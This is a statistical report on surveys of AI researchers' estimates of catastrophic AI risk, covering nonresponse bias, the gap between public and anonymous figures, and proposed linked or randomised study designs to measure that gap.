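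The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They put worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and about superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) in categories separate from existential risk, and Karanam herself says the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". The three categories together cover at most 9.4%, since some answers belong to more than one.

Unlike ESPAI, the survey can show that few of the researchers who respond name extinction as their main concern unprompted. A reader who knows the field only through its most quoted members could easily have expected more of them to.

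### How far off the survey could be

The most cautious approach is to assume nothing about the people who didn't answer. Suppose the response rate is 15%, and 40% of respondents give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Those respondents are 6% of everyone invited. The true share is 6% if none of the nonrespondents would give 10% or more, and 91% if all of them would. For the UCL survey, the same method puts the share who worry most about existential risk between 0.1% and 96%. These bounds are so wide that any useful conclusion from either survey depends on an assumption about nonrespondents.

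It is more informative to ask how much response rates would have to differ between worried researchers and others to distort the result. Worried here means giving a risk of at least 10%. If worried researchers are k times as likely to respond as the others, the odds of being worried are k times as high among respondents as among everyone invited. For example, if 40% of respondents are worried and k is 2, the odds are 40 to 60 among respondents and 20 to 60 among everyone invited, so 25% of those invited are worried.

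| How likely worried researchers are to respond, relative to others | True share who are worried | Response rate among the worried | Response rate among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 57% | 10.5% | 21% |
| Equally likely | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 times | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| 3 times | 18% | 33% | 11% |
| 6 times | 10% | 60% | 10% |

The last row is hard to believe because it would require 60% of worried researchers to answer a vague email about the future of AI progress, nearly the rate Müller and Bostrom got from people who had just attended conferences with them. A factor of two is easier to imagine. Industry researchers responded at 61% of the base rate, so everyone else was at least 1.6 times as likely to respond, and opinion could plausibly affect response rates as much as employer does.

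The claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of disaster is more fragile. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. Such people would not be a majority of all researchers if they were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, which requires response rates of only 17% for them and 13% for the others. None of ESPAI's checks could reliably detect a difference that small. The true median might then be 3% or 4%, which would make the claim false, though the typical researcher would still see some danger.

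## The 2021 test among AI safety researchers

In the spring of 2021, the gap was reversed. Rob Bensinger's survey of people working on AI safety produced higher figures than most that people in the field had published. He had expected this because he thought social pressure was keeping people from publishing high figures.

### A prediction and a survey

The survey grew out of an argument about a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had given a low probability for one kind of AI catastrophe before 2070. Bensinger replied that people in effective altruism had a record of giving low figures in their public writing. He cited Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10%" without an upper bound, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 put the chance of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at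 1–10%. Bensinger believed that researchers were more worried than this, mainly because of the impression he had formed from talking to people at various organisations over the years. He thought they didn't say so publicly because they were afraid of sounding like crackpots or starting a panic.

In 2017, after talking to a researcher from outside MIRI, he had also made a prediction about AI safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He thought at least 80% of them would believe there was a more than 10% chance that unsolved technical safety problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. Carlsmith replied that his own evidence was in some tension with this, and another commenter offered to bet against it.

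Between 3 and 26 May 2021, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. At OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, he asked a representative to forward the survey to everyone who researched long-term AI topics. The 117 is approximate because some representatives guessed the number of recipients. At OpenAI, for example, the survey went to a chat channel of 85 people with a request that only those who fitted the description answer. He got 44 responses, a response rate of about 38%.

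Respondents answered two questions about how likely the future was to be worth "drastically less than it could have been", first because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Bensinger removed the names and shuffled the order before publishing the answers, so the survey was confidential rather than strictly anonymous.

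He also published *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, which let readers guess the results before seeing them. Six people forecast the median answer to the first question, and five guessed too low. Aird guessed 6%, and Sam Clarke, who was working on a similar survey, guessed 5%. The median was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

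Bensinger's prediction failed. Of the 19 respondents who fitted his description, 11 (58%) gave more than 10% on the first question. If the true share had been 80%, a random sample of 19 would include 11 or fewer such people only about 2% of the time. Among technical safety researchers alone, 10 out of 15 gave more than 10%, and a result that low would occur by chance about 16% of the time under the same assumption. The cut-off also matters, since at least two of the 19 answered exactly 10% and were therefore not counted. With the "at least 10%" cut-off that AI Impacts reports for ESPAI, the share would be at least 13 out of 19, or 68%. Bensinger wrote that views had probably shifted since 2017, but that the result also cast some doubt on his original claim.

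Bensinger's failed prediction is weak evidence about whether public figures are too low. He predicted how worried researchers were, while the pressure hypothesis is about the gap between their beliefs and the published figures. Researchers could be less worried than he thought and still be more worried than readers would guess from what they published.

### Fourth out of fifteen

Aird provided the evidence on published figures by comparing the survey with his database of estimates. According to CSER, a research centre on existential risk in Cambridge, three researchers compiled an earlier version between 2017 and 2020 for an academic paper, and Aird combined it with estimates from elsewhere. He calls the database a "living document" that anyone interested in reducing existential risk can help build. Like Wikipedia's table, it has no sampling frame.

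Aird ranked the results of Bensinger's survey roughly fourth highest among 15 estimates. They were notably higher than ten of the others, including those of Carlsmith, Paul Christiano and the philosopher Toby Ord, and a little higher than Ajeya Cotra's. They were similar to or a little lower than Stuart Armstrong's, and lower than Buck Shlegeris's and Jaan Tallinn's.

Two of the ten lower figures came from surveys rather than volunteered estimates. One was ESPAI's first wave, and the other was a survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Excluding these two leaves 12 named estimates. Nine were lower than the 2021 survey's figure, one was about the same and two were higher.

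One more person drawn from the same pool would rank fourth or higher about 27% of the time, so one person's high estimate would not be surprising. But Aird pointed out that the average of 44 people should fall near the middle, especially since most of the published estimates came from people at the organisations Bensinger had surveyed. He said he would have been just as surprised if the average had ranked fourth from the bottom.

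### What the argument assumes

The difference between the public and confidential figures only shows that safety researchers believe higher figures than they publish if both sets come from the same population, answer the same question and date from about the same time, and if the confidential answers were honest. Even then, the difference could have arisen in two ways. People may have lowered their figures for the public (a reporting gap), or the most worried may have published nothing (speaker selection). Aird considered speaker selection and several other explanations, and thought none of them likely to account for a difference this large. Another commenter found both speaker selection and lowered public figures plausible.

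The populations overlapped, but the mix was different. Bensinger gave a breakdown of the answers to his second question:

| Respondents | Number | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they worked at MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Gave another affiliation | 22 | 26% | 28% |
| Gave no affiliation | 17 | 35% | 45% |
| Everyone | 44 | 30% | 40% |

Without the five people from MIRI, the overall mean falls from 40% to about 35%. MIRI staff weren't much more likely to respond than others, since they were 15% of those invited and 19% of those who gave an affiliation. Some of the 17 who gave no affiliation may have worked there too. Without either group, the mean is 28%, still well above the 10% that Ord had published as his estimate for the next hundred years. The MIRI respondents therefore explain part of the difference but probably not all of it.

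One of the public estimates Bensinger had complained about was the 1–10% from 80,000 Hours. He thought it mainly represented the views of the organization's own team, who had talked to safety researchers and then made up their own minds.

The questions also differed. Bensinger deliberately left "drastically less" undefined, and told a reader who asked that losing 10% of the future's potential would count as an existential catastrophe. Ord's definition requires the loss of most of it. Someone who expects humanity to survive but waste a third of its potential could be predicting such a catastrophe under Bensinger's reading but not under Ord's. Respondents' comments show how much interpretation can change an answer. One gave 50% for the second question but said that on the most plausible narrow reading it would be more like 15%. Another gave 56% but would have given 38% on a literal reading.

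Many of the published estimates were also for narrower events. Carlsmith considered one type of scenario before 2070, Ord considered the next century, and Christiano's figure covered only one type of alignment failure. These should be lower than a figure for any AI catastrophe at any time, even if nobody felt any pressure. But Bensinger's questions were limited to particular causes, which should have lowered his results too.

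Timing explains less. The 2008 conference took place before deep learning made people more worried about AI, but Carlsmith published his report in spring 2021.

The hardest assumption to check is that respondents answered honestly. Bensinger, the organiser, was a MIRI employee known to think the risk was high, and he warned that respondents might have wanted to please him or been anchored by the forum argument. Either effect would have made the confidential answers too high. But they could also have been too low. One participant in the discussion remembered filling in another survey, in August 2020, and feeling uneasy about giving 65% to things he expected reputable colleagues to put at 10%. He thought that survey was anonymous and gave his real figures, but a slightly more nervous person might have written 30%.

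### The survey published a week later

Aird objected to the pressure hypothesis because earlier anonymous surveys had given lower risk estimates than Bensinger's. Two of them, the 2008 conference survey and ESPAI's first wave, had medians of 5%. A defender of the hypothesis replied that 2008 was a long time ago, and that ESPAI's machine learning researchers reason quite differently from people in effective altruism. He accepted only the August 2020 survey, whose results weren't out yet, as relevant counter-evidence.

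They appeared on 8 June 2021, a week after Bensinger's. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, had written to 135 researchers at safety and governance organisations, including MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, and 75 of them (56%) had responded. The main purpose was to find out which kinds of AI catastrophe researchers thought most likely, but the survey also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI:

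| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 10% | 23% |
| Within the next 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| At any time, if effective altruists and like-minded people did no further work on AI safety | 25% | 32% |

The median in the first row was a third of Bensinger's, and the mean was 17 points lower. Both should have been higher, because Clarke and colleagues asked about a wider event. They counted war, deliberate misuse and a future in which humanity survives but makes permanently poor use of AI, while Bensinger's second question covered only AI systems that don't do what their deployers intended. Anyone who gives 30% to the narrower event should give at least 30% to the wider one.

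The 17-point difference between the two surveys' means is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if individual answers had a standard deviation of 30 points in both surveys, the difference would be about three standard errors. Clarke and Bensinger discussed it and came up with several other explanations.

The obvious difference between the two samples was the share of MIRI staff. Among respondents who gave an affiliation, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues. Removing those five still leaves Bensinger's mean at about 35%, so roughly 12 points of the 17-point gap remain. Bensinger also included OpenAI and DeepMind (though nobody gave DeepMind as their affiliation), while Clarke and colleagues included more small organisations and policy groups, and asked for people who had taken the time to form their own views about existential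 risk.

The answer formats may also have affected the results. Bensinger's respondents typed in a probability, whereas Clarke and colleagues offered a list of 33 options, starting at 0.0001%. Fourteen were below 10% and two were above 90%, which Bensinger thought made low answers look more normal. Clarke used a list on advice that people reason poorly about very small probabilities when they have to type them in. The list may still have lowered the answers, just as the broad ranges in the Harvard poll may have raised them.

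Clarke suggested that "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely than "existential catastrophe", although the two are supposed to mean much the same thing. Some respondents may also have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, despite the definition in the survey. Bensinger's name on the invitation could have affected who answered and what they said.

No one varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. But two confidential surveys of overlapping organisations, nine months apart, produced means 17 points apart and medians 20 points apart. A difference of that size between Bensinger's survey and Aird's database is poor evidence that researchers hide their views, because changing the survey alone can produce it.

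A reader's impression also depends on which survey they see. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the 2020 survey, reports that individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. It concludes that even people who work on aligning AI mostly put the chance that unaligned AI causes human extinction at about 10%, although the survey question covered much more than extinction. A reader who had seen only Bensinger's results, published a week earlier, would have come away with a figure two or three times as high.

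### The 2026 summit survey

The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed a similar group in February 2026. They asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half the answers were between 14% and 50%, and nine people (15%) gave 70% or more.

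These figures come from 59 people who were invited by the organisers, chose to attend, answered the survey and agreed to let the organisers share their answers publicly. The organisers acknowledge that asking for this permission adds a bias beyond that of attendance, but its direction is unknown. Suppose another 20 people answered but refused publication. The mean for everyone who answered would be 41% if those 20 averaged 60%, and 28% if they averaged 10%. The organisers could check for this bias by comparing the answers of those who agreed with the answers of those who refused.

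The lowest of the 59 answers was 5%, which Grace gives as the median for ESPAI's respondents in 2023. So each of these attendees was at least as worried as the typical machine learning researcher had been. A commenter on the results made a similar point by citing a forecasting tournament in which the middle 90% of estimates by experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) ranged from less than one in a million to 37%. Those estimates covered only extinction, and the range excluded seven people who had answered exactly zero.

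Other commenters objected to how the organisers had chosen and prepared the group. One wrote that the organisers had invited people partly for already sharing a cluster of ideas, given them memos by some of the cluster's most central figures, then polled them and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the answers varied widely. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the memos shaped the answers, but it doesn't address the complaint about invitations.

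Another commenter listed five schools of thought outside the cluster, including MIRI, the campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. MIRI and the pause campaigners would probably have raised the average, while academic machine learning researchers might have lowered it. A third commenter noted that people who work on AI's present harms, and often call themselves AI ethicists, were unlikely to come to a summit on existential security. Another put little weight on anonymous AI safety "experts" of any kind. If the 59 had been named, readers could at least have seen which schools they belonged to.

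### Why the sign changed

People who choose to work on AI safety are likely to be more worried than those who don't. For this reason, *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* objects to citing a survey of long-term AI researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind without a caveat.

In the 2021 argument, one participant described two cases. If everyone's estimate is an unbiased guess with some random error, those who happen to guess too high will go into AI safety, and the field's average will overstate the risk. But if some people are better at noticing danger early, they will go into AI safety too, and the field's average may be more accurate than anyone else's. A survey of the field can't show which case holds, so it's unclear what to do about the selection effect.

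The observed gap between public and anonymous risk figures depends on whether the anonymous survey covers safety researchers or machine learning researchers. In 2021 Bensinger and Aird compared named people in and around AI safety with a confidential survey of safety researchers, and the public figures were mostly lower. People today compare a list of famous names with ESPAI, whose respondents are mostly machine learning researchers with no particular interest in the risks, and the public figures are higher. Because the two comparisons use different anonymous groups, the reversal does not by itself show that experts played down the risk in 2021 and exaggerate it now.

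Replacing ESPAI with the summit survey, while keeping the same eleven public names from the start of this report, shows how much depends on that choice:

| Anonymous survey | Gap between means | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, December 2024 | +23 points | +10 points |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | +7 points | −5 points |

Both rows use the same public figures, but with the summit attendees as the comparison, the gap between the means shrinks by more than two-thirds and the gap between the medians changes sign. Neither row is a like-for-like comparison, because the eleven aren't all safety researchers, and the summit question stops at 2100 while ESPAI's general question has no time limit. Still, someone could cite the first row to accuse the eleven of exaggerating, or the medians in the second to accuse them of holding back.

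## Comparing the same experts in public and anonymously

If publicly stated estimates can look exaggerated next to one anonymous group's and restrained next to another's, a better study would compare each expert's public estimate with the same expert's anonymous one. Several methods do this or come close, and each captures a different part of the observed gap.

| Design | What it compares | What it recovers |
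|---|---|---|
| Linked | Each speaker's public figure and their own anonymous answer | The reporting gap among speakers, person by person |
| Group | A list's average public figure and the same people's average anonymous answer | The reporting gap among speakers, as an average only |
| Screening question | Anonymous answers of respondents who have published an estimate and of all respondents | Speaker selection minus respondent selection |
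| Consent | Anonymous answers of respondents who are willing to be named and of those who aren't | How willingness to be named varies with opinion |

No published study appears to have used any of these designs on estimates of AI catastrophe, although ESPAI's 2023 wave came close.

### Pairing each public figure with an anonymous one

In the linked design, an organiser finds an expert who has said, for instance, 50% in an interview, asks her the same question in confidence, and subtracts her confidential answer from 50%. The average of these differences across experts is the reporting gap among speakers. The views of the rest of the profession don't affect it, because their answers aren't included. The organiser can also see whether an average near zero means that everyone was consistent or that some experts gave higher figures in private and others gave lower ones.

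The organiser must know who gave each answer, so this survey is confidential rather than strictly anonymous. That could deter the people of most interest, such as an AI company employee who says 5% on television but believes 40%. A third party could hold the names and delete them after calculating the difference between each person's public and private figures.

The organiser of an anonymous survey could also ask respondents how much higher or lower their answer is than the last figure they gave in public, to the nearest five points. The organiser would then need neither their names nor their public figures. But respondents whose two figures differ would have to admit to an inconsistency, and some would rather report a difference of zero.

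### Averages without names

The group design avoids linking. An organiser could invite all 37 people with a numerical entry in Wikipedia's table to a survey that stores no names with the answers. If all 37 replied, the average of their public figures minus the average of their anonymous answers would equal the average of the individual differences, so the group design would give the same estimate as the linked design.

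The comparison can mislead when some experts decline the survey. Suppose three experts have publicly said 5%, 20% and 80%, for a mean of 35%. The one who said 80% ignores the survey, and the other two repeat their public figures, for an anonymous mean of 12.5%. The group seems to exaggerate in public by 22.5 percentage points, though nobody has been insincere. If the organiser recorded who responded but not what they answered, as polling stations do with voters, she could drop the 80% from the public mean and find no difference.

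Anonymity is also harder to protect in a small group. If one person on the list is famous for saying 99.9%, readers could guess who gave that answer in the survey. Publishing only averages helps, but even averages can reveal someone's answer. If 20 people have a mean of 40%, and the organiser publishes a corrected mean of 38% after one of them withdraws, anyone can work out that the missing answer was 78%.

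### Asking respondents whether they have spoken

A large survey could ask respondents whether they have ever published an estimate of this risk under their own name. The organisers could then compare the average risk estimate of those who have, the speakers, with the average of all respondents. If the speakers who reply resemble the speakers who don't, the difference is speaker selection minus respondent selection, which is all of the observed gap that comes from comparing different people.

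The eleven people with public estimates average about 41%, roughly 23 points above the 18.3% mean in ESPAI's latest wave. If the ESPAI respondents who had published an estimate averaged 35% in the survey, 16.7 of those points would come from differences between the groups. The other 6 or so would come from the reporting gap and from differences in questions and dates.

This comparison only works if the respondents who say they have published an estimate resemble the people on the public list. A researcher who once posted a figure to a few hundred followers would count as having published one, even if no journalist or Wikipedia editor had picked it up. The survey could separate social media posts, interviews and press coverage, but each category would then contain fewer people. In the latest wave, 1,489 people answered a question about extinction. If 3% of them had published a figure, the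 mean for those roughly 45 people would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, assuming the same spread of answers as in 2023. If 10% had, the margin would be just under 4 points.

ESPAI's closest existing question is about how much thought respondents had given to smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought more gave a median extinction risk of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little. People who publish estimates have presumably thought about the subject, so this hints at positive speaker selection, although the question wasn't about publishing.

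A table in the paper by Grace and colleagues shows a much larger contrast. Of the 1,113 people who had thought more about the subject, 71% gave an "extremely bad" outcome a greater than 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought less about it. These percentages are hard to believe, because they would put about 1,000 people above 10%, while the paper's overall share of 38% implies only about 1,030 at 10% or more. That would leave almost nobody from the 970 or so who had given the subject moderate thought. Another table in the paper gives a median of 5% for those who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them were above 10%. The contrast between 9% and 5% is therefore safer to use.

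Seniority is another rough substitute for the missing question, because interviewers tend to call well-known researchers. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 57.8% of all respondents saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 56.3% of those with at least 10,000 citations and 48% of those with at least 20 years in their field. Prominent researchers in general are therefore no more worried than their colleagues, so if those who speak publicly are unusually worried, fame alone doesn't explain it.

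### The participants who agreed to be named

In their acknowledgements, Grace and colleagues thank hundreds of people who took the 2023 survey and "agreed to be recognized by name", including Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks. Both have also publicly stated AI risk figures within a few months of the survey, which ran from 11 to 24 October. Bengio's 20% appeared in July 2023, and Hendrycks's figure of more than 80% dates from that December.

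The data needed to link two experts' public figures to their survey answers therefore exist, or once did. But the participants agreed only to be thanked for taking part, not to have their answers matched to their names. The invitation promised to anonymise the results, so neither the organisers nor anyone else should try to find either man's answers without his permission. Two pairs are also too few to show much about experts who speak publicly. In addition, the survey randomly gave each participant one of three versions of the extinction question. Only half got the general version, so the chance that both men answered it is about one in four.

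The named participants would be more useful as a group than individually, because the organisers could compare their average answer with that of the participants who didn't agree to be named. If a third of those who answered the general question agreed to be named, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 4 points.

AI Impacts links to a full set of anonymised responses, but neither its page nor the paper mentions a field that records who agreed to be named. If the organisers kept that information with the answers, they could publish separate averages for those who agreed and those who didn't. This would be safer than adding the field to the public file, because anyone trying to find a particular researcher's answers could use the field to narrow the search.

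Even a clear result would be difficult to interpret. Being named in the acknowledgements does not reveal a respondent's opinion, so someone who puts the risk at 60% can accept the thanks as comfortably as someone who puts it at 1%. Equal averages among named and unnamed respondents would therefore not show that opinion has no effect on who states a figure publicly.

A future survey could end with a more relevant question: "May we publish your answer to the extinction question with your name?" Refusals would identify the people unwilling to attach their name to that particular number. Those who agreed could then change their number before publication. Any change would be a reporting gap on the same question and the same day, as the identity for the observed gap requires. Some people might leave their number alone only because the organisers would see the edit, so this method would probably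 understate the gap.

### How many experts a study needs

The number of pairs that a linked study needs is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d²

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences between public and anonymous answers, and d is the average difference that the study is meant to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at the usual 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a true difference of size d, at 80%. If s is 15 points and d is 5, the study needs about 71 people.

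Nobody has measured s for AI risk, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Standard deviation of the differences | People needed to detect 5 points | Smallest difference detectable with 37 people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 32 | 4.6 points |
| 15 points | 71 | 6.9 points |
| 20 points | 126 | 9.2 points |
| 30 points | 283 | 13.8 points |

If the standard deviation were 15 points, a study of all 37 people in Wikipedia's table would have only about a 53% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points. If only 18 took part, the chance would be about 29%.

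But a 5-point difference is much smaller than the disputed gap of around 23 points. If exaggeration accounted for the whole gap, about six pairs would be enough to detect it with a standard deviation of 15, and about 16 pairs with a standard deviation of 30. Wikipedia's list is therefore long enough to test whether experts greatly exaggerate in public, but too short to rule out slight overstatement or understatement.

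These calculations treat the 37 people as a sample of a larger group of speakers. If the claim is only about those 37 and all of them answer, there is no sampling error, and the only noise is that a person might have given a different number on another day.

The group design is much less precise if the analyst must treat the public and anonymous figures as unrelated. The public figures in Wikipedia's table have a standard deviation of about 33 points. If the anonymous answers were equally spread out, detecting a 5-point difference would take nearly 700 speakers instead of 71. Pairing each speaker's two answers helps because someone who says 90% in public probably gives a high number anonymously too, and subtracting one answer from the other removes what they have in common.

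### When a difference isn't misreporting

An expert's public and anonymous figures can differ simply because she changed her mind between giving them. Only 5 of the 37 figures in Wikipedia's table date from 2026, and at least 14 are from before 2025. Hendrycks's estimate rose by about 60 percentage points in two years, so one outdated figure like his could shift the average difference for all 37 by more than 1.5 points. The best remedy is to ask each expert for a new public figure at about the time of the survey.

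A new figure would also help with differences in wording. Of the 37 entries, 21 are ranges or bounds, and subtracting an anonymous 60% from "10–90%" requires first deciding what the range means. In a linked survey, the organiser could repeat the question each expert originally answered in public, with the same outcome and deadline, and then ask everyone a standard question. The difference between an expert's two anonymous answers would show how much the wording matters. The group design can't do this, because a question tailored to one expert would identify whoever answered it.

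Journalists and editors can also create a gap between an expert's public and anonymous figures. Suppose an expert has no firm view and says 20% in half of her interviews and 40% in the other half. If headlines favour the 40%, only that figure reaches the lists. In an anonymous survey she would be equally likely to give either figure, so her answers would average 30%. She would seem to exaggerate by 10 points in public, although she never tailored her answer to her audience. The more the media prefer striking numbers, the more of this false exaggeration a linked study will find. Asking the same people for a second anonymous answer a few weeks later would show how much their figures vary when they have no audience.

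A difference of zero can also mislead. An expert often quoted as saying 50% may give the same figure in an anonymous survey out of habit, or to avoid feeling like a hypocrite. Researchers might get around this by asking for the chance of human-level AI and the chance of catastrophe if it arrives, then multiplying the two. An expert who has memorised one number probably hasn't memorised two others that produce it. But changing the question brings back the problem of wording, so the survey should also ask the familiar question afterwards.

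Finally, some listed people will refuse to take part. If 22 of the 37 took part and had an average reporting gap of zero, while the other 15 exaggerated by 10 points each, the average gap across all 37 would be about 4 points. People whose public figures differ most from their private views have the most to lose from a study like this, so refusals could well hide some of the gap.

ESPAI's organisers might get a better response than most. In their paper and on the survey's web page, they thank at least six people in Wikipedia's table for help with the research: Nate Silver, William MacAskill, Max Tegmark, Daniel Kokotajlo, David Krueger and Hendrycks. People who know the organisers are more likely to reply, but they could also be less frank, particularly in a linked survey where the organisers would see both numbers.

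### Forecasters with and without their names

Economic forecasters already answer both named and anonymous surveys. About 40 of them contribute each quarter to the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which publishes their forecasts without names. They also contribute to many surveys that name them. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) reports evidence that they give the same forecast to both kinds of survey out of convenience.

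A linked study of these forecasters would find a reporting gap of about zero, but that wouldn't show that their named forecasts are sincere. Gemmi and Valchev conclude that strategic motives distort both their named and anonymous forecasts. They reason that if a forecaster reports what she really expects, information she already had shouldn't predict her errors, but in this survey it does. The forecasters give too little weight to information that everyone has, such as the previous round's average forecast, and too much to their own information, as they would if each wanted to be right when everyone else was wrong. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the forecasters' real beliefs vary 20–80% less than their answers do.

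As a check, they ran the same test on forecasts by the Federal Reserve's own staff, which are written for internal use and stay unpublished for five years, and found no such pattern. This supports their explanation, but the staff are different people from the private forecasters and may just forecast differently. The estimate of real beliefs also depends on their model of what forecasters want.

AI researchers have no quarterly forecast to copy from one form to another, so most of them may not share the economists' habit. The habit seems more likely to affect the few whose figures are already on public lists, and they are the people a linked study would recruit. The test needs forecast errors, which nobody will ever have for extinction, but researchers could still apply it to the same experts' forecasts of nearer events, such as the year an AI system passes some milestone.

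Stock analysts' forecasts, by contrast, did change when names were removed. In *Anonymous Forecasts*, Lin studied Thomson Reuters' switch to anonymous analyst research. After the switch, the anonymous analysts' earnings forecasts were less optimistic and more accurate than those of analysts who were still named. The effect was stronger for analysts who were hard to identify from other sources, which makes it more likely that anonymity was the cause. It was also stronger at brokerages that had no investment banking relationship with the company being forecast, perhaps because analysts at the other brokerages still felt pressure from their employers, who knew who they were.

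The direction of the effect probably doesn't transfer to AI, because stock analysts have their own reasons to please the companies they cover. But if anonymity works best for people nobody can identify, it may do little for a famous AI researcher in a group of 37.

### Interviewing the same people twice

Survey methodologists have a similar problem when a web survey and face-to-face interviews produce different results. Different people may have answered, or the same people may answer differently when an interviewer is in the room. A second round of interviews can separate these two explanations. The organisers first assign people at random to answer online or face to face. Interviewers later approach both groups face to face and repeat some of the questions.

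After the second interview, both groups have answered face to face, so their answers can be compared directly. Suppose 30% of web respondents say they feel unsafe at night, compared with 20% of people interviewed face to face. If 24% of the web respondents say so when an interviewer later asks them in person, then 6 of the 10 points come from answering online rather than in person, and the other 4 come from who responded to the web survey.

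For AI risk, an anonymous survey could replace the second interview. The organisers would send it to everyone on a public list and to a random sample of researchers who have never published a figure. If the listed experts averaged 40% in public and 36% anonymously, and the other researchers averaged 16% anonymously, reporting would account for 4 points of the 24-point gap between 40% and 16%, and selection for the other 20. As long as few researchers have published a figure, those 20 points would be very close to speaker selection as the identity defines it. Nonresponse could still distort the result, especially if the two groups replied at very different rates.

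The method also assumes that the first answer doesn't influence the second. That assumption is fairly safe for someone who filled in a form about street crime a few weeks earlier, but less so for an expert whose figure people have been quoting for three years.

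## Randomising attribution, and adjusting without an experiment

When an expert gives a figure twice, once in public and once anonymously, the first answer can influence the second. Organisers can avoid this with an experiment in which they ask each expert only once and randomly choose whether to publish the answer with the expert's name. Random assignment puts similar people in both groups, so if their averages differ by more than chance would explain, attribution must be the cause.

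### How the experiment works

1. The organisers define a reference population and invite people from a list of its members.
2. They show each person the question and explain that a random draw will decide whether the answer appears with a name. Anyone who wouldn't accept both outcomes leaves the experiment at this point.
3. A computer assigns everyone else to a named arm or an anonymous arm and tells them which.
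4. Both arms answer the same question in the same format.
5. The organisers close the survey, compare the two averages and only then publish the named answers, so that nobody sees a colleague's figure before giving their own.

The named arm's mean minus the anonymous arm's mean estimates the average reporting gap, P − A, among the people who accepted the draw.

Braghieri (2021), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, ran a similar experiment in which students at the University of California, Santa Barbara rated their agreement with statements on subjects such as trigger warnings and reparations for slavery. He promised one group complete anonymity and hinted to the other that fellow participants might see their answers and names. The second group's answers were on average 0.24 standard deviations closer to the views that students considered socially acceptable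 on campus. ESPAI's 2023 answers had a standard deviation of 23 points, so an effect of the same relative size would move AI risk figures by about 5.5 points. AI researchers may react quite differently to being named, but a study should probably be able to detect a gap of about 5 points.

### Why agreement has to come first

Suppose 600 researchers are ready to take an anonymous survey. The organisers split them at random into two arms, each with 240 calm people, who put the risk at 5%, and 60 alarmed ones, who put it at 50%. The true mean in each arm is 14%, and everyone answers honestly.

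If the organisers announce the arms before anyone has agreed to be named, all 300 people in the anonymous arm answer. In the named arm, only 90% of the calm people and 40% of the alarmed ones answer. That leaves 216 calm people and 24 alarmed ones, whose mean answer is 9.5%. Attribution seems to lower answers by 4.5 points, although nobody has changed their answer.

A different pattern of refusals would produce the opposite error. If 60% of the calm people and 90% of the alarmed ones stayed in the named arm, its mean would be 17.3%, and researchers would seem to exaggerate by 3.3 points.

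Medical journals have faced the same problem with peer reviewers. In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) randomly assigned BMJ reviewers to stay anonymous or be named to the paper's authors. Of the 125 reviewers first invited in each arm, 23% declined in the anonymous arm and 35% in the named arm, a barely statistically significant difference. This suggests that about one in six of the reviewers who would have worked anonymously refused to be named. If one in six of the 300 researchers in the named arm refused, and all who refused were alarmed, that arm's mean would fall from 14% to about 7%.

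In a later BMJ trial, 471 reviewers agreed to take part before learning whether the journal might post their signed reports on its website (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web*). Nobody withdrew after learning which arm they were in, so refusals could not make the arms differ.

### Who is left out

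When people are asked first whether they are willing to be named, the result covers only those who agree. In the BMJ trial, 568 of the 1,039 reviewers approached (55%) declined to take part. More than two-thirds of the first-choice reviewers who declined were too busy or never replied, so many may have had no objection to publication. The trial found no important effect on the quality of reviews. But van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledge that the prospect of publication might have a larger effect on reviewers in general, because those who took part were already happy to have their signed reports published.

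In the example with 300 researchers per arm, asking first would remove the reluctant people from both arms. Both means would be 9.5%, correctly indicating no reporting gap among those who remained. But suppose the 36 alarmed people who dropped out of each 300 would say 20% if pressed for a public figure. Their reporting gap would be −30 points, so the average gap for all 300 people would be −3.6 points, while the experiment's estimate would still be zero.

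People who accept the random draw also differ from those who already speak publicly. Many of them would never have volunteered a figure, while a famous scientist who regularly gives one may be too busy for a survey. The experiment therefore doesn't directly measure the reporting gap among speakers, which is the term that appears in the identity for the observed gap.

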